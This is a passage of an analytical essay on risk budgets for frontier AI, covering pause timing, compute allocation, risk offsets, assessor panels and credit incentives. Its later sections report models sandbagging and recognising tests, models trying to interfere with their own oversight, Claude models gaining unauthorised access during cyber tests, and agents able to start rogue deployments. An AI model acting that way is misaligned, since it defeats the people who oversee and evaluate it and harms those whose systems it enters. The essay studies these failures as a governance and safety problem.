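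Stronger AI models may be better at safety research, and Nick Bostrom has argued that a later pause could be worth more for this reason. When Gan lets research become three times as productive over the development period, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the knowledge instead stops being useful as models become stronger, the best time to pause moves to month 2, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. With both changes together, the best time is month 9, and the risk is 27% instead of 30%. The case for safety first is therefore strong but not universal, since waiting helps a little under assumptions chosen to favour it.

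Waiting for better research assistants also carries a danger that Gan's test leaves out. The AI Futures Project favours delaying the use of new models in AI research partly because stronger systems could sabotage the work and align the next model to themselves. If the AI systems doing the safety research are untrustworthy, their extra productivity may be worth little.

A pause can lower the total risk and still come too late to keep a promise. Gan's ceiling applies to every month, and at full speed the hazard crosses it in month 13. Gan writes that "a late pause cannot repair a violation that occurs before it begins". To keep the promise, a pause has to start before the hazard crosses the ceiling and last long enough to protect all later development. If the ceiling is about three times looser, research becomes more productive over time, and half of the early knowledge is lost, a 12-month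 pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the company starts sooner, it hasn't learned enough to protect the final models, and if it starts later, it has already broken the ceiling.

### Who gives up the computing power

Safety research, capability research and customers compete for the same machines. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of them should get less computing time. Gan's model limits how much customers can lose, rather than capping the hazard, and finds the lowest risk within that limit. In the main case, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of development, or about two months' worth.

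If the company raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to about 15% and holds it there, the whole-period risk falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third in safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the risk falls to 51%. Customers lose the same amount under both plans, and neither delays a model. Safety research is most valuable early on because it protects more of what follows. Customers also lose less then, because the models are weaker and the company has less computing power to take away from them. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

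Taking the computing power from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time, but customers have to wait longer for better models. Which source hurts customers less depends largely on whether they can use the computing power that becomes free when development ends. If they can use it at once, delay hurts them a lot, and it is better for them to give up some service now. It also depends on how much computing power research already takes. Gan calculates that once research takes more than 64%, slowing it hurts customers less, no matter how much of the freed computing power they can use. In the first half of 2026, according to accounts that Gan cites, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on paying customers. Much of the rest went to research, but some went to free users and internal use, so research's share may be above or below 64%.

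These are large reductions in risk, but a 51% chance of permanently losing control is still about 25 times the 2% allowance in the ledger. A regulator that gave credit for every percentage point of risk removed could reward a company for a plan the public would never have accepted.

### How much depends on judgement

Gan does not present these figures as estimates, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The learning rate comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how fast researchers would have to learn for the pause to reduce the risk that much. The model therefore shows what follows if safety research is that productive, but provides no evidence that it is.

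If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the safeguards can increase risk. If it is half as productive, and full speed still carries a 75% risk, a company that obeyed the ceiling would finish 25 months late and raise the whole-period risk to about 82%, because it would spend so long operating dangerous models. If research taught nothing, even a rule that held capability research to a small share of computing power would add about five percentage points. Much safety work may also help build stronger models. If a fifth of the computing power for safety had this effect, the ceiling would raise the risk by 24 points. A regulator that granted credit for hours of safety research, without checking what the research achieved, could reward all of these outcomes.

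Gan also counts danger only until the final model arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains the assumption behind this, which is that an expert-level AI still under human control could help to align its successors. The paper on computing power includes a case in which the danger continues after that model arrives. In that case, a rule that Gan chose for doing reasonably well across many assumptions leaves a 99% risk.

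The starting risk matters as much as the learning rate. Gan notes that other forecasts are lower than 75%, including surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. A company has to cut its cumulative hazard by a factor of about 69, or about six halvings, to bring a 75% risk down to 2%. From 5%, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Two regulators who agreed about the value of safety research could therefore disagree about whether a developer had any allowance left.

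## Whether lowering other dangers can make up for AI risk

For a society, the nearest counterpart to carbon removal is using AI to lower dangers unrelated to AI, much as a company can remove carbon dioxide that somebody else emitted. AI might, for example, help stop pandemics early or prevent a nuclear war. If it lowered such dangers enough, humanity could face less total risk than if nobody had built it.

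### A century with and without AI

Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of ending humanity each year. Over a century, this comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. Suppose also that building advanced AI adds a single 3% risk at the start but, if humanity survives, halves the annual risk from other dangers from then on. The total risk over the century is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.9995^100, or 7.7%.

The total can therefore end up lower with AI than without it, although people still ran the 3% risk. If that catastrophe happens, AI never gets to lower the other dangers. If it doesn't, the benefit builds up slowly:

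| Years from now | Total risk without AI | Total risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 61 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 80 | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.7% |

For the first 61 years, the world with AI has the higher total.

If the other dangers together pose a 0.1% yearly risk, halving them for a century can make up for an AI risk of at most 4.9%, and eliminating them can make up for at most 9.5%. The AI Futures Project estimates a 75% risk at full speed, far more than either. To make up for that, AI would have to eliminate the other dangers for almost 1,400 years.

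The other dangers may also be too small for reducing them to make up for much AI risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points coming from AI. If so, eliminating every other danger would lower the risk by only about 2 points by 2100, and any further compensation would have to come later. These forecasts may be too low, since forecasters gain nothing from being right about extinction.

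### Less time in dangerous conditions

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Their simplest model has only state hazard, which depends on how advanced technology is. As in Gan's model, passing through a level of technology in half the time roughly halves the risk at that level.

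Speed helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. A risk that stays constant, as in Ord's example, makes catastrophe almost certain in the end, so stopping at a dangerous level would not prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

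A second model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. A planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely in this model, the benefit of consumption has to level off towards a ceiling. If it grows without limit, the planner keeps accepting too much danger in exchange for more consumption.

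In one illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Skipping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, enough to make up for a one-off risk of about 1.1%. To make up for a 3% risk, AI would have to move the world forward by about 24 years along the same hazard curve.

### Where faster progress adds risk

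The result depends on safety speeding up along with everything else that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative hazard stays finite. For instance, if technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If technology speeds up enough while safety keeps to its old schedule, the cumulative hazard has no limit and catastrophe becomes certain. An AI that accelerated every science except the science of controlling AI would cause this kind of lopsided speed-up.

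Speed also doesn't reduce step hazard if each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments done one at a time, going faster adds risk. Good policy can offset some of this, because some safeguards cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens, for example, protects against leaks from every laboratory in the area. Much of the danger from building stronger AI is step hazard, so the simplest version of the argument doesn't apply to it.

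The models with a planner also assume governments spend sensibly on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they cite researchers who think current policy is far from optimal. They say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity already faces other existential risks. A well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases, help governments avoid war and defend against new biological weapons.

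His numbers come mostly from medicine. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it at once would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

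This is a different bargain from the one in the century example. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, so a longer life for them can outweigh a higher chance of extinction. His formula for the best launch date shows how much this matters. Suppose that the AI risk starts at 20% and that safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The table compares launching on the date that maximises the life expectancy of existing people with launching on the date that minimises extinction risk over the century, again assuming that AI halves other dangers of 0.1% a year:

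| Aim | Wait before launch | AI risk at launch | Extinction risk over the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for existing people | 8 months | 18.6% | 23% |
| Lowest extinction risk | 36 years | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| No AI | | | 9.5% |

Someone who wants the lowest extinction risk should keep delaying AI until another year of safety work would remove less risk than the delay adds. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed AI risk against background risk in a similar way and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The result depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without AI and how quickly safety improves.

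Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled the wider question. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had left the analysis of existential risk for future work, which he might never do. He also told readers that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

### How much prosperity is worth the risk

Growiec and Prettner are much less willing to accept AI risk. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between a world without an AI takeover, in which the economy grows by 1.75% a year, and one in which AI takes over all important decisions. After a takeover, growth might reach 30% if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies at once if it doesn't.

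The planner's answer depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. With a discount rate of 3%, a planner whose risk aversion is 1 would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept 0.28%, and at 2 only about 0.001%. Above 1, the benefit of consumption has a ceiling, so even explosive growth makes people only a little better off, while in an extinction they would lose everything.

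In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, too, humanity has a chance of surviving only under the same ceiling, so the two papers are less opposed than they appear. Theirs is mainly about dangers that people will face anyway and can leave behind sooner, while the other is mainly about a new danger that people could refuse.

Growiec and Prettner leave out extinction risks unrelated to AI, so their model doesn't count any benefit from AI reducing them. If AI also permanently halved a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the realistic planner would accept an AI risk of roughly 1.9% instead of 0.28%. That is still below the 3% risk in the century example, because most of the reduction in other risks comes late in the century, and a 3% discount rate gives little weight to disasters avoided then.

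### A present risk for a forecast benefit

Critics can object that the 3% risk comes now, while the safer century is only a forecast. Philosophers have raised a similar problem with carbon offsets, and *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) suggests that the delay between emitting and offsetting can increase risk.

Defenders can reply that the 3% is also a forecast, and that the other dangers are already here. But if AI fails to lower them, the total risk for the century is 12.2% instead of 7.7%. If those are the only two outcomes, building AI reduces expected risk only if the chance that it halves the other dangers is above about 60%. AI might even increase them. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or set off a major war. He uses this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist,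 but it also weakens the case for counting safety from war and disease as a likely benefit.

### Who carries the risk

The people exposed to the 3% risk did not agree to it, and some of them would not live long enough to benefit overall. AI raises the chance of dying in a global catastrophe from 3.9% to 4.9% for someone with 40 years left, but lowers it from 7.7% to 6.8% for a child with 80 years left.

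Barry and Cullity (2021) concluded that an action that lowers risk can sometimes justify another that imposes too much of it. According to Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, they distinguish offsetting by "sequestering" (taking one's own carbon back out of the air) from offsetting by "forestalling" (preventing emissions from another source). They think sequestering often makes the original action permissible, but forestalling typically doesn't. Using AI to prevent a pandemic resembles forestalling, since it reduces a different risk and leaves the AI risk as it was. Berkey is sceptical of the distinction between sequestering and forestalling.

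The reply to the objection that people haven't consented to AI risk is that they didn't consent to the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics either. A government that forbids AI also decides for everyone, including people whom AI would have saved. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, because they can't wait for better medicine. But not everyone who might gain wants the gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

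The reply works better for a public decision than for a developer's own decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the choice, and think these people seem unusually willing to accept existential risk.

### Other ways to get the same safety

Governments could make pandemics and wars less likely without building dangerous AI. In the century example, if vaccines, treaties and weaker AI systems could cut the other dangers by a fifth, the world without advanced AI would be as safe as the world with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue that encouraging vaccine research while discouraging work that helps people engineer pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

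A defender of such offsets can answer that the dangers remain despite decades of other methods for reducing them, and that some protection may require very capable AI. That is fair, but it justifies counting only the reduction that would not have happened otherwise, and a regulator would have to estimate that amount.

Society could also spend money on reducing the AI risk itself. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. Its baseline assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of the AI risk. Halving the 3% AI risk would lower the century's total risk from 7.7% to 6.3%.

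### A limit on AI risk or on total risk

Under a 2% limit on AI risk, no developer could run an AI that carries a 3% risk, however much it reduced other dangers. If the limit instead covered all existential risk, as Ord's budget for humanity's whole future does, a regulator could count those reductions. An 8% limit for the century would then allow the AI, while a world without the AI would exceed the limit.

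A limit on AI risk alone could forbid something that makes humanity safer overall. But a developer controls its own AI, not whether governments go to war. Under a limit on total risk, its allowance could shrink because of a crisis it had nothing to do with, or grow because a treaty had made war less likely. Assessors would also need to forecast every major danger for a century before they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule.

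A limit on total risk also lets several developers claim the same benefit. If three developers each run a 3% risk and each promises to halve the other dangers, each can show that its project alone would lower total risk from 9.5% to 7.7%. But if their systems together halve those dangers only once, total risk with all three is 13.2%.

A government could use the total to set a limit on AI risk and then hold developers only to that limit. It would count the expected benefit once and divide the resulting allowance among all developers. In the century example, three developers sharing the break-even risk of 4.9% would each get about 1.7%, and the world would still be no safer than without AI.

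## Whether a safety gain can be shown well enough to be credited

A regulator can hold a developer to a 1.7% allowance only if it can tell a 1.7% risk from a 3% one. The arithmetic so far has taken such figures as given. Two people who agree on all of it can still disagree about whether to credit a safety gain if one thinks nobody can estimate a catastrophic risk that precisely.

### Counting tonnes and judging risks

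No sensor can measure catastrophic AI risk the way one in a chimney can measure a power station's carbon dioxide, so assessors have to combine tests, audits, incident counts and expert opinion. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned online guide to rationing the risks of handing work to AI systems, rates direct testing as accurate but incomplete, and a company's own claims as unreliable unless somebody checks them.

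A record without catastrophes does little to show that a developer has reduced its risk. If the risk is the same every month and nothing happens for n months, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the monthly risk is below about 3/n. Showing this way that the risk is below 0.1% a month would take 3,000 months, or 250 years. Developers release stronger models every few months.

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for a long series of them. They trace a possible accident back to the failures that could cause it, such as a stuck valve, and combine the probabilities. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe early attempts to do something similar for AI, including nine models of cyberattacks. Loss of control is harder to model because there are no historical data on it, and researchers have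 hardly studied how far expert opinion can substitute for such data. They also warn that a single score can make an uncertain estimate look precise.

Even a formal guarantee doesn't remove the problem. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) prove that a monitoring system can keep an AI system within a risk budget if certain assumptions hold. Their system infers the risk from how the AI behaves in use and never observes it directly. This could work well for small, frequent harms, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, there is nothing to check the inference against.

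Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm raise a broader objection in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They accept that AI brings real dangers, but want people to examine the path to each catastrophe and the assumptions behind it before trusting a precise-looking probability. A regulator who took this advice could still require particular safeguards, but would have no number from which to calculate credit.

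### Averaging the assessors

The AI Futures Project relies on outside assessors for its 1% monthly cap and accepts that their estimates are subjective. It proposes a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company.

Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company breaks the cap, although two of the three think it is well within it. This is the right way to combine the figures if each assessor is equally likely to be correct. The table shows what happens to the average after various changes:

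| What changes | New average |
|---|---|
| A safety gain halves the two lower estimates | 1.1% |
| A safety gain halves the highest estimate | 0.7% |
| The most worried assessor leaves the panel | 0.3% |

The credit for a safety gain therefore depends mostly on whether it persuades the most worried assessor. Replacing that assessor lowers the average more than any research result in the table, without making anyone safer. A regulator that wants to credit improvement over time has to keep the panel and weights the same across years and companies.

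The AI Futures Project has doubts of its own. It expects companies to press the assessors for lower estimates, and thinks it would be difficult to design an institution that could resist. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove a judgement was biased. And estimates for the coming months may give companies too little reason to do alignment research whose benefits arrive later.

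The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as the catastrophe. An AI takeover could happen in many steps, from a company's chief executive losing the ability to switch off its data centre to the deaths of a billion people. The group leans towards the early markers, because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time the late ones are reached. Early and late markers could have very different probabilities, so a credit calculated for one marker can't offset risk measured by another.

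*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends relying less on such estimates. Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which they need to act), and base their decisions mainly on those. The paper argues that risk thresholds are better in principle but harder to evaluate reliably. Under this approach, a safety gain would count as a safeguard the developer needs anyway, and there would be no running risk allowance to refill.

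Companies have also published little about the total risk allowance that a safety gain would restore. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Some companies had also weakened commitments without a clear justification. If an outsider checked only whether a company met its standard, a weakened standard could look like a safety gain.

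### What the published assessments contain

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates its risks in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By April 2026 Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in steps that the company calls "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

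These ratings give the direction of change but not its size. If "very low" means a 0.01% risk a year and "low" means 0.1%, the company is now using up its allowance ten times faster. If they mean 0.4% and 0.5%, it is using up its allowance only 25% faster.

Individual employees do give numbers. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he meant within ten years and without proper safeguards, and that he called current risks low. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 0.09% a month. But Hubinger evidently expects most of the danger to come later, so a regulator couldn't tell from his figure how much risk to count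 against a developer's allowance this year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, is the closest equivalent to the outside assessors in the AI Futures Project's scheme. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The AI Futures Project notes that the assessment gives no numerical risk estimates, which the project's scheme would need.

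METR sometimes contradicts a company. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this rating. In November METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

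The reviewers depend on the company's cooperation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's November study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. That may well be true, but the public could not check a credit that rested on redacted evidence.

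### Tests from carbon crediting

A carbon credit lets its buyer emit a tonne because somebody else has avoided or removed one. Risk managers have a comparable rule, "globally at least equivalent", which accepts a risk if it is offset by an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Applying such a rule requires adding different risks together, and Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' safety policies say little about how to do this. The Delegation Risk Framework guide describes hypothetical "trust offsets", in which a developer funds safety measures elsewhere, and attributes the failures of carbon markets to weak verification.

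Some carbon credits have paid for cuts that would have happened anyway, such as protecting a forest that nobody planned to fell. Others relied on inflated baselines. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let rich countries buy emission cuts from poorer ones, refrigerant factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product that is a powerful greenhouse gas. Some factories appear to have made more of it while the credits were on offer.

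Whether a safety gain would have happened anyway matters only when a regulator limits something other than risk, such as computing power. Suppose the regulator sets a cap that corresponds to a 2% risk, assuming that routine improvements will cut the danger of each unit of computing power by a quarter. If the developer instead halves the danger per unit, the regulator can raise the cap by half and keep the risk at 2%. If the regulator forgets that it already counted the routine improvements and doubles the cap, the risk rises to about 2.7%.

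A credit can also fail because the gain doesn't last. In 2021 the Bootleg Fire in Oregon burned forests that companies had paid to keep standing as offsets. Offset schemes often hold back some credits as insurance against fires, but nobody knows how large such a reserve should be for safety methods that stop working when stronger models arrive.

Suppose a method for detecting deception initially lowers a developer's risk by 0.5 percentage points a year. If its benefit stays constant, it prevents about 1.5 points of risk over three years. If the benefit halves every year, it prevents about 0.63 points, and if AI progress is twice as fast and the benefit halves every six months, 0.36. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.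 A regulator that granted the full 1.5 points at the start could therefore credit about four times the real gain. It would be better to credit the reduction year by year, while checking that the method still works.

Some safety gains last only as long as a company keeps paying for them. The AI Futures Project's examples of safer but more expensive designs include systems that avoid long chains of reasoning people can't interpret. A developer that earned credit for such a design could switch to a cheaper one the next year, and the credit would then have to end.

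Tests also become less useful as models improve. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic is less confident about its rating for automated research because its best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. Credit based on a saturated test would depend on opinion about what the test can't measure.

Danger can also move elsewhere, as when protecting one forest sends the loggers to the next. Anthropic doesn't plan to release an internal model, called Model 2, that appears to be stronger than its best public one. Keeping it private prevents outsiders from misusing it. But Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment less likely to come from external use than from use inside the company, so a credit for withholding the model should cover only the smaller part of the misalignment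 risk. If a developer withdraws a model and its customers move to a less careful rival, total risk could rise.

Carbon trading has had a problem with double counting, where the country selling a cut also counted it towards its own target. Rules under the Paris Agreement now require the seller to add the tonnes back to its own emissions total. AI risk allowances could have a similar problem. Suppose three AI companies each run a 1% risk, and one of them publishes a method that halves the danger at all three. Total risk falls from about 3% to about 1.5%. If the inventor gets credit for the whole 1.5-point reduction, it can run a 2% risk. The other two can return to 1% each, because the method also freed up half of their own allowances. Total risk would then be about 4%, more than before the invention. A regulator could avoid this by rewarding the inventor with money instead, or by lowering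 the other companies' allowances to match.

### When models recognise the test

Much of the evidence that a model has become safer comes from tests that give it a chance to misbehave. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its August report that its models may recognise such tests more consistently than researchers believe. The models may also "sandbag", deliberately performing worse than they can on a test of dangerous abilities.

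Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests, researchers measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.6%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.4%. The successor looks four times safer, but its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests, but acknowledges that its methods for measuring how often models recognise tests are imperfect.

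AI systems now do some of the safety research. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports on the documents Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its planned share sale, which warned that misaligned behaviour by its models could compromise this research and make safety assessments too favourable. Anthropic also disclosed that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms for evaluating or overseeing them. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone don't show that anyone has overestimated a safety gain. The attempted interference is better evidence. A regulator should be reluctant to credit a gain that only AI systems have measured.

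Real incidents can reveal what a test misses, if somebody finds them. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. In August these revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

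Four incidents are too few to show whether safety is improving. If they were independent and the underlying rate stayed the same, a later period with as much testing would still have two or fewer incidents about a quarter of the time. But they were not independent, because all four happened in tests by one outside partner, which had left the models connected to the internet by mistake. Correcting that mistake should prevent similar incidents, but it doesn't make a model any less likely to break into a system when it gets the chance.

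### When later evidence changes a past estimate

Corrections to a developer's record can raise or lower the estimated risk, but most of those published in 2026 raised it. Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is reports that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk became less favourable in retrospect once it disclosed the gap. The fourth cybersecurity incident also came to light months after it happened.

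But suppose that later evidence makes the past look safer. A developer trains a new model when nobody can yet tell whether it is dangerous. In 10 of 100 possible worlds, the model is dangerous and has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and in the other 90 it is harmless. The true risk is 5%, and the regulator deducts 5% of the developer's allowance.

Of 100 worlds, five end and 95 survive. In each surviving world, researchers eventually find out whether their model was dangerous. The regulator refunds the whole charge in the 90 worlds where it was harmless and raises the charge to 50% in the five where it was dangerous. Each correction looks reasonable, but the average charge across the 95 surviving worlds is 5 × 50% ÷ 95, or 2.6%, about half the true risk of 5%.

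The rest of the charge belonged to the five worlds that ended. The regulator there would also have recorded a 50% risk, but nobody survived to record it. With those worlds included, the average returns to 5%. The size of the error depends on how deadly the dangerous models are:

| Chance that a dangerous model kills everyone | True risk | Average charge in surviving worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
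| 10% | 1% | 0.91% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.99% |

The refunds do little harm for dangers that people usually survive, but they remove almost the whole charge for the deadliest ones. A model with a 90% chance of killing everyone adds less to the average record than one with a 50% chance, because people are less likely to survive to report it.

The refunds matter more if the developer repeats the gamble. Suppose it trains a new model of this kind every year for ten years. Of 100 worlds where this happens, 40 end. In 35, every model is harmless, and after ten refunds the developer appears to have used none of its allowance. In the other 25, people survive at least one dangerous model. A regulator in one of the 35 worlds would see a perfect record and might let the developer continue, even though the ten years carried a 40% risk.

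The allowance limits the gambles people take before they know the outcome, so a developer should be charged even for a model that turns out to be harmless. Some people will find this unfair, since nobody was ever in danger from the model. But a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and finds the road empty has still broken the rule, and punishing only drivers who met another car would permit far too much overtaking on blind bends.

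A regulator could refund part of the charge. If it kept 2.5% for each harmless model and charged 50% for each dangerous one, the average across the surviving worlds would be exactly 5%. But to choose the 2.5%, the regulator has to know that dangerous models kill half the time and that a tenth of all models are dangerous. Across all the surviving worlds, only 5 in 95 models would be dangerous, about half the true share, so survivors who relied on their own experience would refund too much.

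The simpler rule is to keep the charge as it stood when the developer took the risk, and correct it only for mistakes about the situation at the time. Assessors would correct it if they discovered that a safety filter was off or that the arithmetic was wrong, but not because the risk caused no harm. New evidence should still change the estimate for the next model. If assessors discover that one training method produces harmless models, they have a reason to charge less the next time a developer uses it.

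We know only about the mistakes we survived, because if a faulty filter had led to a catastrophe, nobody would have been left to report it. The estimates therefore need a cautious margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for a safety margin to cover assessment errors and failed safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

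## Whether the prospect of credit encourages more risk

Even a regulator with reliable estimates would have to consider how offering credit changes what developers do before they earn any. Opponents expect credit to tempt careful developers into taking more risk now. Defenders worry more that a developer that has reached its limit will have little reason to improve, or even to stay in the scheme, if it cannot earn back any of its allowance.

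### The temptation to run risk early

Suppose a developer can launch a model now or after six months of safety work. Launching now earns it an extra $2 billion and adds 0.5 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If the developer can't earn the half point back, it permanently loses a quarter of its 2% allowance. It expects that loss to cost $3 billion in later business, so it waits. But if it sees a 60% chance of earning the half point back through safety research, the expected cost falls to $1.2 billion, and it launches now.

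The public bears the extra half point of risk whether or not the research succeeds. An emitter that expects later carbon removal is similarly tempted to overshoot, but the removal lowers the temperature if it happens. Successful safety research lowers only future risk, so the developer has the same incentive to overshoot but can make up for less of it.

The prospect of credit will lead a developer to launch early whether it sincerely expects its research to work or is only pretending to, so a regulator can't solve the problem by working out which developers mean well.

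### Having no way back

Safety research makes a developer's remaining allowance last longer, but that reward disappears once the allowance is used up. A developer that has run a 2.5% risk against a 2% allowance could halve the danger of every future model and still not be allowed to build one.

A company that has used up its allowance would do better to dispute the past estimate. If it can persuade assessors that the first year's risk was 1.5% and not 2.5%, it can operate again. It also has a reason not to look for problems. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents like the ones it had already disclosed. Under a ledger that only adds risk, a company that ran such a search would risk losing its permission to operate.

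A developer can also leave the scheme. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) discusses a contract under which companies stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities, and notes that a company could ignore the contract and pay the fine. The AI Futures Project considers a voluntary version of its risk cap and compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by racing while the others hold back, but all do better if nobody races than if everyone does. It suggests that trusted risk assessments could let companies slow down step by step, but calls this very fragile because a single frontier company could defect and set everyone racing again.

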